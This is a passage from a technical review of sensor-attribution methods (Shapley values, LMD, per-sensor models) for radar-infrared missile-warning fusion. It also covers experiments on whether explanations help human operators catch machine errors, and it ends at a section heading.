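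MCal would be risky to use when a whole sensor is missing. Sridhar and colleagues fit the adjustment so that the model's answer on an incomplete input matches its answer on the complete one. That is sensible if the missing parts are mostly irrelevant, such as the background of a brain scan. In a warning model, it would pull the radar-only score towards the score with both sensors, and could hide the difference that an analyst wants to measure. Sridhar and colleagues' measure of bias has a similar problem, because it counts any shift in how often the model predicts each class, even though a model that relies on radar to recognise attacks should report fewer of them without it.

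A more direct remedy is to include missing inputs in training. Jain and colleagues retrained their models with half the patches removed at random, which reduced the bias in the ResNet. Engineers could switch off each sensor at random during training, so that the model learns to treat a blank frame as missing input. The attributions would then describe the model that the crew uses, whereas ROAR evaluates a retrained substitute.

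### Independent or conditional replacement

Two sensors that observe the same missile produce correlated data, and researchers disagree about how to choose substitutes in such cases. With independent replacement, an analyst draws infrared frames from the whole archive, whatever the radar shows tonight. With conditional replacement, the analyst uses only frames from events whose radar data resembled tonight's. If r is tonight's radar record, the two versions of the radar-only score are:

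independent: s(radar) = average of the model's output for r and f, over all frames f

conditional: s(radar) = average of the model's output for r and f, over frames f recorded alongside radar data like r

If the sensors' data is uncorrelated, the two versions agree. An example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how much they can differ when the data is correlated. A radar and an infrared sensor each read either "attack" or "no attack". The two readings are equally common, and the sensors match in 98 percent of cases. The model outputs the radar's reading and ignores the infrared sensor. The table shows the average probabilities of attack for an event in which both sensors read "attack".

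| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 50% | 50% |
| Radar alone | 100% | 100% |
| Infrared alone | 50% | 98% |
| Both sensors | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value of radar | 50 points | 26 points |
| Shapley value of infrared | 0 points | 24 points |
| Leave-one-out effect of radar | 50 points | 2 points |
| Leave-one-out effect of infrared | 0 points | 0 points |

The model uses only radar, but conditional replacement assigns almost half the credit to another sensor. The leave-one-out effects are also misleading, because they make radar appear to barely matter. Infrared passes the sufficiency test with a score of 98 percent, although the model does not use it.

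The 98 percent figure estimates how often the model reports an attack when the infrared data looks as it does tonight. Kumar and colleagues describe using this kind of indirect credit to detect when a model relies on a stand-in for information it shouldn't be using. But while a crew would learn something about the infrared data from the figure, they wouldn't learn whether the model had used it.

Independent replacement never gives credit to an input that cannot affect the model's output. Its results can depend heavily on unfamiliar cases, however. Suppose the two sensors agreed in every training case. Three models would then give the same answers on all the training data: one that copies radar, one that reports an attack only if both sensors show one, and one that reports an attack if either does. For an event in which both sensors show an attack, independent replacement gives these leave-one-out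 effects, with radar first:

- Copies radar: 50 and 0 points
- Requires both sensors: 50 and 50 points
- Accepts either sensor: 0 and 0 points

The model that accepts either sensor uses both, but neither gets any credit. The three models differ only in their outputs for mismatched pairs, which were absent from the training data. Conditional replacement never creates a mismatched pair, so it gives both sensors zero credit in all three models. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional replacement and replacement that allows mismatched pairs a "catch-22".

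*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes choosing between independent and conditional replacement according to the purpose. Rejected loan applicants want to know what the model did, which favours independent replacement. Biologists looking for the genes behind a disease care more about relationships in the data, which favours conditional replacement. Not everyone accepts this division. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional replacement in risk management because independent replacement tests models on unrealistic inputs.

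Other methods try to keep the substitutes realistic. Sridhar and colleagues list *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), by Frye and colleagues, among the methods that average a model's output over plausible replacement values. Realistic substitutes reduce the risk of extrapolation, but if "realistic" means that the infrared values must match the radar, an unused sensor can again receive credit.

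Independent replacement is the better choice for a crew that wants to know what its own model did, because it tests the model on mismatched pairs, including the false alarms that dual phenomenology is meant to catch. Engineers would first have to include enough mismatched pairs in training for the model's outputs on them to be meaningful.

Correlation also makes attributions depend on what the analyst counts as a separate sensor. In event A from the theory section, either sensor alone was enough for +4, and each had a Shapley value of 4. Suppose the infrared data comes from two satellites with identical views, and the analyst counts them separately. Any one of the three sources is enough for +4, so each receives 8/3, or about 2.7. Radar's value has fallen by a third, although the model and the event are the same. Kumar and colleagues prove that redundant inputs cause this kind of shift in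 general. They also discuss a proposal to give credit to whichever input causes the other, but that wouldn't help here, because the missile causes both the infrared signal and the radar echo.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties:

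- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the substitute inputs.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley-based methods such as SHAP have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's rate of change along a path from a substitute input to the real one.

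The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, with some of the substitutes outside the range of interest. Its second assumption is that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

Under these conditions, suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two accounts of how the model responds to small changes in a feature. For example, the output might rise with the feature, or it might stay flat. Whatever rule they use,

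specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss gives specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the present input but receive the same attribution. For example, suppose two models' scores depend only on radar signal strength, which is 5 tonight and 0 in the substitute. The first model's score jumps from −4 to +4 at a strength of 1 and stays there. The second model's score rises steadily from −4 at 0 to +4 at 5. Completeness requires an attribution of 8 for both. If tonight's signal had been 4 instead of 5, the first model's score would not have changed, while the second model's would have dropped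 by 1.6.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions showed if an output would rise with a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

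The theorem implies that a zero attribution for radar doesn't show that the model would ignore a change in the radar signal, and a positive one doesn't show that a stronger signal would raise the score. Treating each sensor as a single unit doesn't avoid this problem, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features.

Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a model's rate of change correctly describes its response to very small changes. An analyst can also skip attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will answer questions about sensitivity, though the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. A radar record may contain thousands of numbers,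 so searching all its small variations would be infeasible, but replacing the whole record takes only one run.

### Four exact scores and the remaining choice

This is the best reply to the theorem for two sensors. Parcalabescu and Frank had to sample combinations because they treated every word and image patch as a separate part, but with two sensors an analyst can run all four combinations. For a given pair of substitutes, the scores have no sampling error and directly show what the model does when each sensor's data is replaced. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also gives some theoretical support for working with whole groups. It proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

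An attribution formula can mislead even when the scores it uses are exact. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that matters to a prediction. Suppose two sensors produce a score of −4 with neither, −8 with radar alone, 0 with infrared alone and +4 with both. This might happen if a radar track resembles a known satellite, which lowers suspicion by itself, but lies directly on the path of a plume. Adding radar first lowers the score by 4 and adding it last raises the score by 4, so its Shapley value is zero. But without radar, the probability of an attack would fall from 98 to 50 percent. An analyst would see radar's effect immediately by looking at the four scores.

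Designers still have to choose the substitute. In the event at the start of this section, the blank frame and the quiet frame both produce exact scores, but radar is sufficient only with the blank frame. Designers could show both results with labels such as "infrared off: +4" and "infrared clear, no launch: −2". This takes only one extra run and would let a crew see that the radar data was enough for the model's verdict, but that a clear infrared view of an empty launch area would have overturned it.

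Engineers would still need to check that the model handles a missing sensor properly. They could switch off infrared in many simulated events and look at the ones the model scored at about 98 percent. If the model treats the blank frame correctly, and the mix of events matches its training, about 98 percent of these events should be attacks. This check covers only ordinary errors, not explanations that people deliberately make misleading.

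## Studies of networks that fuse radar, lidar, camera and infrared data

Researchers can test attribution methods on real sensor data from self-driving cars. Many experiments use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Its labels give the positions of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, so researchers can use them to check what a network detected, but not which sensor it relied on.

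### How Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition divides an output

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* presents a method (LMD) that follows each sensor's data through a trained network. Most of a neural network consists of weighted sums, which are easy to divide between sensors, but the activation functions between the sums are harder to divide. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the camera contributes −5 to a sum and the radar contributes 3, the total is −2 and ReLU outputs zero. There is no obvious way to divide that zero between the two sensors.

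LMD avoids the problem by making the network linear for one scene at a time:

1. It runs the network with data from all the sensors and records the ratio of output to input at each activation function. For ReLU the ratio is 1 if the number got through and 0 if it didn't.
2. It replaces each activation function with multiplication by the recorded ratio. Some networks also rescale their values according to the current input, and LMD fixes that scale too.
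3. It runs the data through again, keeping separate totals for the camera, the radar and the bias, which comes from constants built into the network.
4. At the output, the three components add up to the network's original score.

The main tests used SimpleBEV, a network that draws a map of nearby vehicles seen from above. LMD therefore produces a camera map, a radar map and a bias map. In one scene, the radar map clearly shows a vehicle that is faint in the camera map. An engineer could use such maps to trace a false detection to a faulty radar return.

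Unlike exact Shapley values, LMD needs only two runs, however many sensors there are. It also leaves the network's output unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy.

### What the swap tests measured

The paper tests LMD with the swap mentioned earlier, replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene. It compares each component before and after the swap by correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and about 0 if they have nothing in common. If LMD separates the sensors well, the figures should be low in the first column and high in the second.

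| Network | Component | Correlation after swapping its own data | Correlation after swapping only other sensors' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Camera and radar | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| All three | Radar | 0.03–0.04 | 1.00 |
| All three | Camera | 0.14–0.15 | 1.00 |
| All three | Lidar | 0.20–0.23 | 1.00 |

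With three sensors, the tests swapped two at a time, so each component has two figures. Results were similar for CRN, a camera-radar network with a different design.

The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the paper records the activations once, from the original scene, and uses the same linear network before and after the swap. That network calculates the camera component from camera data alone, so changing the radar data could not have affected it. If LMD had recorded the activations again after the swap, as it must for any new scene, the camera component could have changed.

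The low figures in the other column show that each component responds to its own sensor, but they depend on how LMD handles the network's constants. With one alternative set of rules, the radar component's correlation after a radar swap was 0.50 instead of 0.05.

The paper also compares LMD with SHAP, the Shapley-based method. In the camera-radar network, SHAP's results for the camera before and after a radar swap had a correlation of 0.69. Combining LMD with SHAP raised this to 0.94, which the paper presents as an improvement. But changing the radar data may also change the camera's influence on the network. If the radar stops detecting a vehicle that both sensors had detected, the network may depend more on the camera, and a good attribution method should report that change, even though the test counts it as an error.

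### Why a radar component is not a radar verdict

The main weakness of LMD is that the activations recorded in the first run depend on all the sensors. The radar component is therefore what the radar data contributes after the other sensors have helped determine which activation functions let it through. This can be very different from what the network would produce from radar alone.

Three invented networks illustrate this. Each sensor's reading is 1 if it shows an attack and 0 if it doesn't, and max(0, …) is the ReLU function. The networks compute these log-odds of an attack:

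accepts either sensor: 4 − 8 × max(0, 1 − radar − infrared)

requires both, version 1: −4 + 8 × max(0, radar + infrared − 1)

requires both, version 2: −4 + 8 × radar − 8 × max(0, radar − infrared)

If both readings are 1, all three networks return +4. LMD divides that score as follows:

| Network | Radar component | Infrared component | Bias | Actual score from radar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
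| Accepts either sensor | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Requires both, version 1 | +8 | +8 | −12 | −4 |
| Requires both, version 2 | +8 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

In the first network, either sensor is sufficient for an attack verdict. But the two readings together make the input to ReLU negative, so LMD records a ratio of zero, which blocks both sensors' data and gives all the credit to the bias. Leave-one-out effects were also misleadingly zero for both sensors in event A of the theory section.

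The other two networks return the same score for every combination of readings. Switching the sensors off in turn would therefore give identical results for both, but LMD assigns infrared 8 in one and 0 in the other. Adding the bias back to the radar component doesn't help. In version 2 that gives +4, which looks like a full attack verdict from radar alone. The network actually returns −4, because without the infrared reading the ReLU lets through a number that cancels the radar signal.

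The paper's bias maps suggest that the problem extends beyond toy examples, although some of these errors may cancel out in real networks, which contain many activation functions. The bias receives no sensor data in the second run, yet its maps highlight some vehicles. The paper attributes this mainly to the recorded activations, which carry over a pattern from the first run.

CRN raises another difficulty because it uses attention, which multiplies features from one sensor by features from another. LMD can't assign the product to either sensor, so it adds the product to the bias. A warning model might use such a product to check whether a radar track matches an infrared plume. LMD would then put the result of that check in the bias, where a crew would be unlikely to look for it.

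The paper acknowledges that these interactions remain an open problem. It also warns of "misleading reassurance", because the fused decision can be wrong even when the division between sensors is clear.

### How much driving networks rely on lidar

Ablating a sensor across a whole test set is a simpler way to measure a network's reliance on it. In driving studies, removing lidar has usually reduced performance more than removing the camera.

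The imbalance was extreme in the networks that *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested, which in effect depended on lidar alone. When all the lidar points were missing, the fused detectors found no objects, although the cameras were still working. When each object had a 50 percent chance of losing all its lidar points, performance fell by about half, even though the affected objects were still visible in the images.

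Newer networks cope better with losing a sensor, at least when they are trained for it. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with sensors randomly switched off, with a dropout probability of 15 percent. The detector kept 85.2 percent of its mean average precision (mAP) without the camera and 67.3 percent without lidar. mAP rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there.

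These figures are enough to calculate Shapley values if the detector would score zero with neither sensor. Lidar accounts for 59 percent of the performance and the camera for 41 percent. Their interaction is about −53 percent, which means that the two sensors are heavily redundant for this detector. The 2022 networks, in contrast, scored nothing from the camera alone, so the camera could not serve as a backup for lidar even if the two sensors shared information.

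Partly blocking a sensor can do less harm than losing it completely. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a fused detector with a clear camera view and 90 percent of the lidar blocked consistently did better than one using only the blocked lidar. When the camera was blocked instead, the clean lidar data largely made up for it.

These figures are averages, so a sensor with a small average contribution can still change an individual decision. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this for cameras.

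### Running separate detectors side by side

If engineers give each sensor its own model, they don't have to divide a fused output among the sensors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, for example, used separate camera and lidar detectors.

Of 187,544 objects in nuScenes, the camera and lidar detectors both found 37.8 percent (about 70,900). Only the camera detector found 8.6 percent (16,100), only the lidar detector found 22.4 percent (42,000), and neither found 31.2 percent (58,500). The last column of this table is an added calculation of how many objects both detectors would have missed if their misses were unrelated.

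| Distance | Both (%) | Camera only (%) | Lidar only (%) | Neither (%) | Neither, if misses were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 21 |
| 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 13 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 27 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 48 |

The detectors missed the same objects much more often than they would have by chance. Distance explains part of this, but the pattern remains within each distance band, probably because small or partly hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect. So two sensors' errors can be related even when the sensors use different physical effects and separate models.

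These errors are all missed detections, because the study covers only real objects and records whether each detector found them. It doesn't measure how often both detectors report an object that isn't there, which is the more dangerous error for a warning crew. According to the study, false detections would need their own set of categories.

At least one detector found 68.8 percent of the objects, but a car that required both detectors to confirm an object would respond to only 37.8 percent. These figures don't apply to missile warning, because a burning rocket motor is very different from a distant traffic cone. But engineers could compile the same table from simulated launches, by region and missile type, before deciding whether to require confirmation from two separate detectors.

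A per-sensor verdict also depends on the quality of the model that produces it. With the best of three camera detectors, 13.7 percent of pedestrians fell into the camera-only group, compared with 6.4 percent with the weakest detector on the same images. Similarly, if the radar model in a warning system detected no attack, a better model might still find signs of one in the same data.

The study used its results to map how reliable each sensor is at each position around the car. Adding this map to four fused detectors raised their mAP by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Engineers can inspect the map before deployment, which they can't do with the weights inside an ordinary fused network. However, the map describes typical reliability, not what either sensor detected in a particular event.

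### When one confident modality is wrong

In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used disagreements between separate verdicts to look for cases where one modality had misled the fused answer. To recognise emotions in video clips, they queried a language model separately about the words, the voice, the visible scene and all three together. Each query returned several possible emotions with confidence scores, and the fused answer was the emotion with the highest total score.

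They flagged a modality as a potential saboteur if it gave at least 70 percent of its confidence to a wrong answer. They counted the sabotage as successful if the fused answer was the same wrong one. They caution that this doesn't prove the modality caused the error, because others may have supported the same answer. In their tests with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, voice was the most frequent saboteur.

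With GPT-5-nano, adding up separate answers instead of using a single query about everything raised accuracy from 27 to 36 percent on one dataset, lowered it from 38 to 33 percent on another and made almost no difference on a third. Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to rate the quality of its data in each query and gave more weight to answers with better ratings. This didn't reliably improve accuracy and in one case lowered it by 8 points. Engineers would therefore need to check a sensor model's confidence against past cases before displaying it to a crew.

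The sabotage test requires knowing the right answer, so a crew couldn't run it during an alarm. They could see that one sensor's model assigned high confidence to an attack and the other's didn't, but not which model was wrong. The experiment also separated only the data. The same language model answered every query, so its answers could share errors.

### Radar, infrared and military targets

None of the driving studies above pairs radar with infrared. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* leaves radar and thermal sensors to future work.

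Vakil's thesis, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable Heterogeneous Fusion Performance for Target Tracking* (2025), is closer to the military case. Partly funded by the US Air Force, it measures sensor contributions in networks that identify vehicles trying to avoid detection. The sensors are video cameras, microphones, ground-vibration sensors and passive radio receivers, which, unlike radar, pick up existing signals without sending out their own.

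In one scenario, a vehicle enters a garage and an identical one drives out. The cameras alone can't reliably detect the switch, so the network could benefit from using its other sensors. This would also be a good test of attribution. If the network identified the vehicle correctly and not by luck, a correct attribution method should give the other sensors more credit at the moment of the switch.

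Vakil reports performance as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed targets and false alarms. The best camera-only model scored 0.88, and the best radio-only model scored 0.56. Combining the decisions of separate models gave scores between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on how they were combined. The best network that processed camera and radio data jointly scored 0.97. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how they prepared the radio data, so joint processing may not account for the entire gap.

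Two of the four-sensor networks scored 0.98, but Shapley values indicated that one relied less on the camera than the other. The networks differed only in how they prepared the radio data. A crew therefore couldn't use its model's accuracy, or measurements on a similar model, to work out how its own model used the sensors. The difference in reliance is an estimate, however, because the thesis doesn't compare its Shapley values with known contributions.

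The Air Force Research Laboratory describes a programme that is closer still, at least in its targets. The programme fuses data from several sensors to identify mobile targets and short-range ballistic missiles despite camouflage and deception. It uses both decision-level fusion, which combines separate decisions, and feature-level fusion, which combines the data earlier. The laboratory calls decision-level fusion "flexible" and feature-level fusion "high performance", which suggests the same trade-off as in Vakil's results. In its public description, the laboratory says that fusion reduces false alarms from decoys but gives no figures for each sensor's contribution.

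The laboratory found that combining two optical bands helped in difficult light. Mid-wave infrared made up for poor visible and near-infrared images at night. In the early morning, targets blended into the background in mid-wave infrared, and the visible and near-infrared images compensated. Averaging either band's contribution across these conditions would hide this change.

### Cost, accuracy and proof

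A design between full fusion and separate models might keep some of the advantages of both. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* gives each modality its own output, which measures the evidence for each possible answer, and combines the outputs with a fixed rule. A missing sensor counts as no evidence, so the design doesn't need a substitute input. It also calibrates its predictions separately for every combination of available sensors, so a radar-only prediction would have its own coverage guarantee.

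The network mixes data from the different sensors in a shared part before producing a separate output for each. If radar and infrared are both on, the evidence credited to radar may already reflect infrared data. Switching infrared off would prevent this, though the radar-only result would still come from the same model as the fused one.

The main options compare as follows for a system with two sensors, radar and infrared:

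| Design | Computation | Accuracy lost | What a strong radar result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD on a fused model | Two runs | None | Radar data raised the score, given activations that both sensors determined |
| Switching off sensors in a fused model | Up to four runs | None, unless the model needs retraining to handle missing data | The same model would report an attack without infrared data |
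| Separate models with combined scores | One run of each model | Usually some | A model that never receives infrared data reports an attack |
| Separate models alongside a fused model | One run of each of three models | None | The same as for separate models |

The driving results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using separate models. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* reports an mAP of 55.0 for the camera detector and 65.5 for the lidar detector. Combining the two detectors' scores gave 66.7, while four detectors that fused the data earlier scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The separate models therefore scored 0.6 to 5.4 points lower, depending on the fused detector used for comparison. The largest of these losses might justify giving up separate verdicts, but the smallest hardly would.

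Keeping the fused model and adding two separate ones avoids the loss but requires training and maintaining three models. The separate models also wouldn't explain the fused one. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* points out that if a fused network finds a vehicle that a camera-only network missed, it would be wrong to conclude that radar made the difference. The two networks had different training data and may use the same image differently. But if the camera-only network finds the vehicle, the camera data must have been sufficient.

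Confirmation requires only that second kind of inference. Suppose the fused model gives a 98 percent probability of attack, the infrared model gives 97 percent and the radar model gives 5 percent. The crew would know that radar hadn't yet confirmed the attack, even though they wouldn't know why the fused score was so high.

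## Experiments on whether explanations help people check a machine's decision

A crew could have a perfectly accurate attribution display and still accept a false alarm. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice a machine's mistakes, mostly with online volunteers who priced apartments, judged reviews or solved mazes, and more recently with professional fraud analysts. Most of the explanations didn't help, and some made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The ones that helped suggest what a warning display would have to offer.

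### Early experiments on transparency and acceptance

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are better at spotting a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others saw the same prediction and the model's formula.

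The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen the formula corrected this price less than people who hadn't. The published test statistics imply a small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment (1,250 participants) and 0.3 in the second (750 participants). Still, participants who saw a simple version of the formula were the best at predicting the model's output.

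Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were too busy with the formula to notice the odd mix of rooms. In the last experiment, they pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those then shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. A warning crew could similarly note what each sensor showed before looking at the fused verdict, if time allowed.

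In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared explanations with a simpler aid, the machine's confidence score. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People and machine were about equally accurate on each task, so participants couldn't get the best results by copying the machine. Everyone who had the machine's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

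On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and the machine scored 84 percent. People scored 89 percent when they saw the machine's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlights for that answer. In none of the tasks did any explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence. The averages don't show that explanations often raised accuracy when the machine was right and lowered it when the machine was wrong.

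The book reviews were an exception. When the machine was wrong about a book review, highlighting improved participants' accuracy by about 5 percent. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the machine less.

When the machine was unsure, the researchers also highlighted evidence for both possible answers. Participants then agreed with the machine less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, as a crew would after deciding to distrust a fused decision.

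### Mazes and the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a task on which explanations did help people reject wrong answers. The 731 participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

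In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance (accepting wrong suggestions), but only in the largest mazes. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.89 to 2.76. In small mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them little work. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium mazes but didn't find one.

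The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path, but participants had to trace them through the maze step by step. The directions worked no better than showing the AI's answer alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version that coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though the true rate is uncertain with so small a group.

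### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this because anyone can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that influenced a machine's rating of a review usually doesn't help in this way. If a review begins with praise and ends by calling the film terrible, a machine may classify it as positive and highlight the praise. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the machine, the reader still has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

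To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies and ask whether a person and machine together outperformed either alone. In 21 tests, the explanation didn't allow verification and the pair didn't outperform both. In three more, the explanation didn't allow verification and the pair succeeded, but people did as well without the explanation. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair succeeded. This pattern is limited evidence because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. The maze studies are stronger evidence because they directly varied the effort of checking.

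*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a somewhat different account, in which an explanation helps if it gives people information about the right answer that they lack. In this 2025 reanalysis of two earlier experiments, explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but added little to what they already knew when judging sentiment. Fok and Weld count experiments on deceptive reviews as failures, partly because they expect people with the machine's help to do better than the machine alone. In one such experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the machine's help, but the machine alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. Neither standard quite fits missile warning, where a crew might not improve average accuracy but still be worth having because it caught one false alarm.

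### A percentage bar and two tracks

Suppose a display attributes 60 percent of an attack verdict to radar and 40 percent to infrared. The crew can't check this split against the sensor data, because the split describes what happened inside the model. Even a correct split doesn't show whether there is an attack. If the radar had misidentified a satellite as a warhead and the model had carried that error into its verdict, the split might be the same.

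With two separate tracks, the crew could follow the radar track backwards and see whether it leads to the place and time of the infrared plume. This comparison could expose an error in one sensor, but not a fault that fed consistent false data into both.

A failed comparison is harder to interpret. Fok and Weld point out that if the path given as an explanation goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Likewise, if the tracks don't match, the second sensor hasn't confirmed the attack, but there may still be one. For example, the missile might be below the radar's horizon.

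Per-sensor verdicts fall between the bar and the tracks. A crew can see at once whether the verdicts agree but needs the underlying data to check either one. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, similarly distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Showing the tracks belongs to the first group, and showing the attribution belongs to the second.

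An attribution could still reveal a serious fault in some cases. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. A crew would have similar grounds for suspicion if the display credited most of an attack verdict to a radar they knew was off for repairs. But Fok and Weld expect such obvious signs to be rare, because a machine can be wrong for a plausible reason. An attribution of 60 percent to radar, for instance, looks plausible. A machine can also be right when its explanation looks wrong. For example, a crew could reject a real warning if they mistook the zero leave-one-out effects in event A of the theory section for a fault.

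### Recent tests with correct explanations and professional analysts

Much of the research in earlier sections aims to make attributions more faithful to the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps people. They showed 200 online participants wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a bump in the line pointed up or down. Random peaks and valleys disguised the bump, and highlighting showed where to look. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting to cover only part of the bump.

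Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap of highlighting and bump (%) | Correct predictions (%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
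| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness mattered, since people shown the two least accurate displays were close to guessing. The difference between the 100 and 85 percent groups could be due to chance. But even with perfect highlighting, many participants stayed near 50 percent while others did very well, and most couldn't name the pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only in the group with perfect highlighting, so a crew's satisfaction with a display would be weak evidence that it worked.

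This experiment measured understanding but couldn't test whether people catch errors, because the simulated AI never made any. The random peaks and valleys may also have made a perfect score impossible. Still, the highlighting directed people to the relevant part of the data, which a percentage for a whole sensor doesn't do.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a study closer to professional work. Most of them work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, on real transactions and four public datasets about credit, income and health risks. For each case, the reviewers saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons based on the chart. The study compared eight ways of calculating these values against showing no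 explanation.

None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. These estimates are imprecise. For the best version, a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

However, three versions of the explanation raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49 to 58 percent. The largest increase came from conditional replacement, which can credit a sensor that the model ignores. Better scores on deletion tests were not associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence.

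Oliveira e Silva and colleagues infer a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily, because confidence was higher but accuracy was unchanged. Bansal and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they compared people's decisions on the cases where the machine was wrong.

### From these participants to a trained crew

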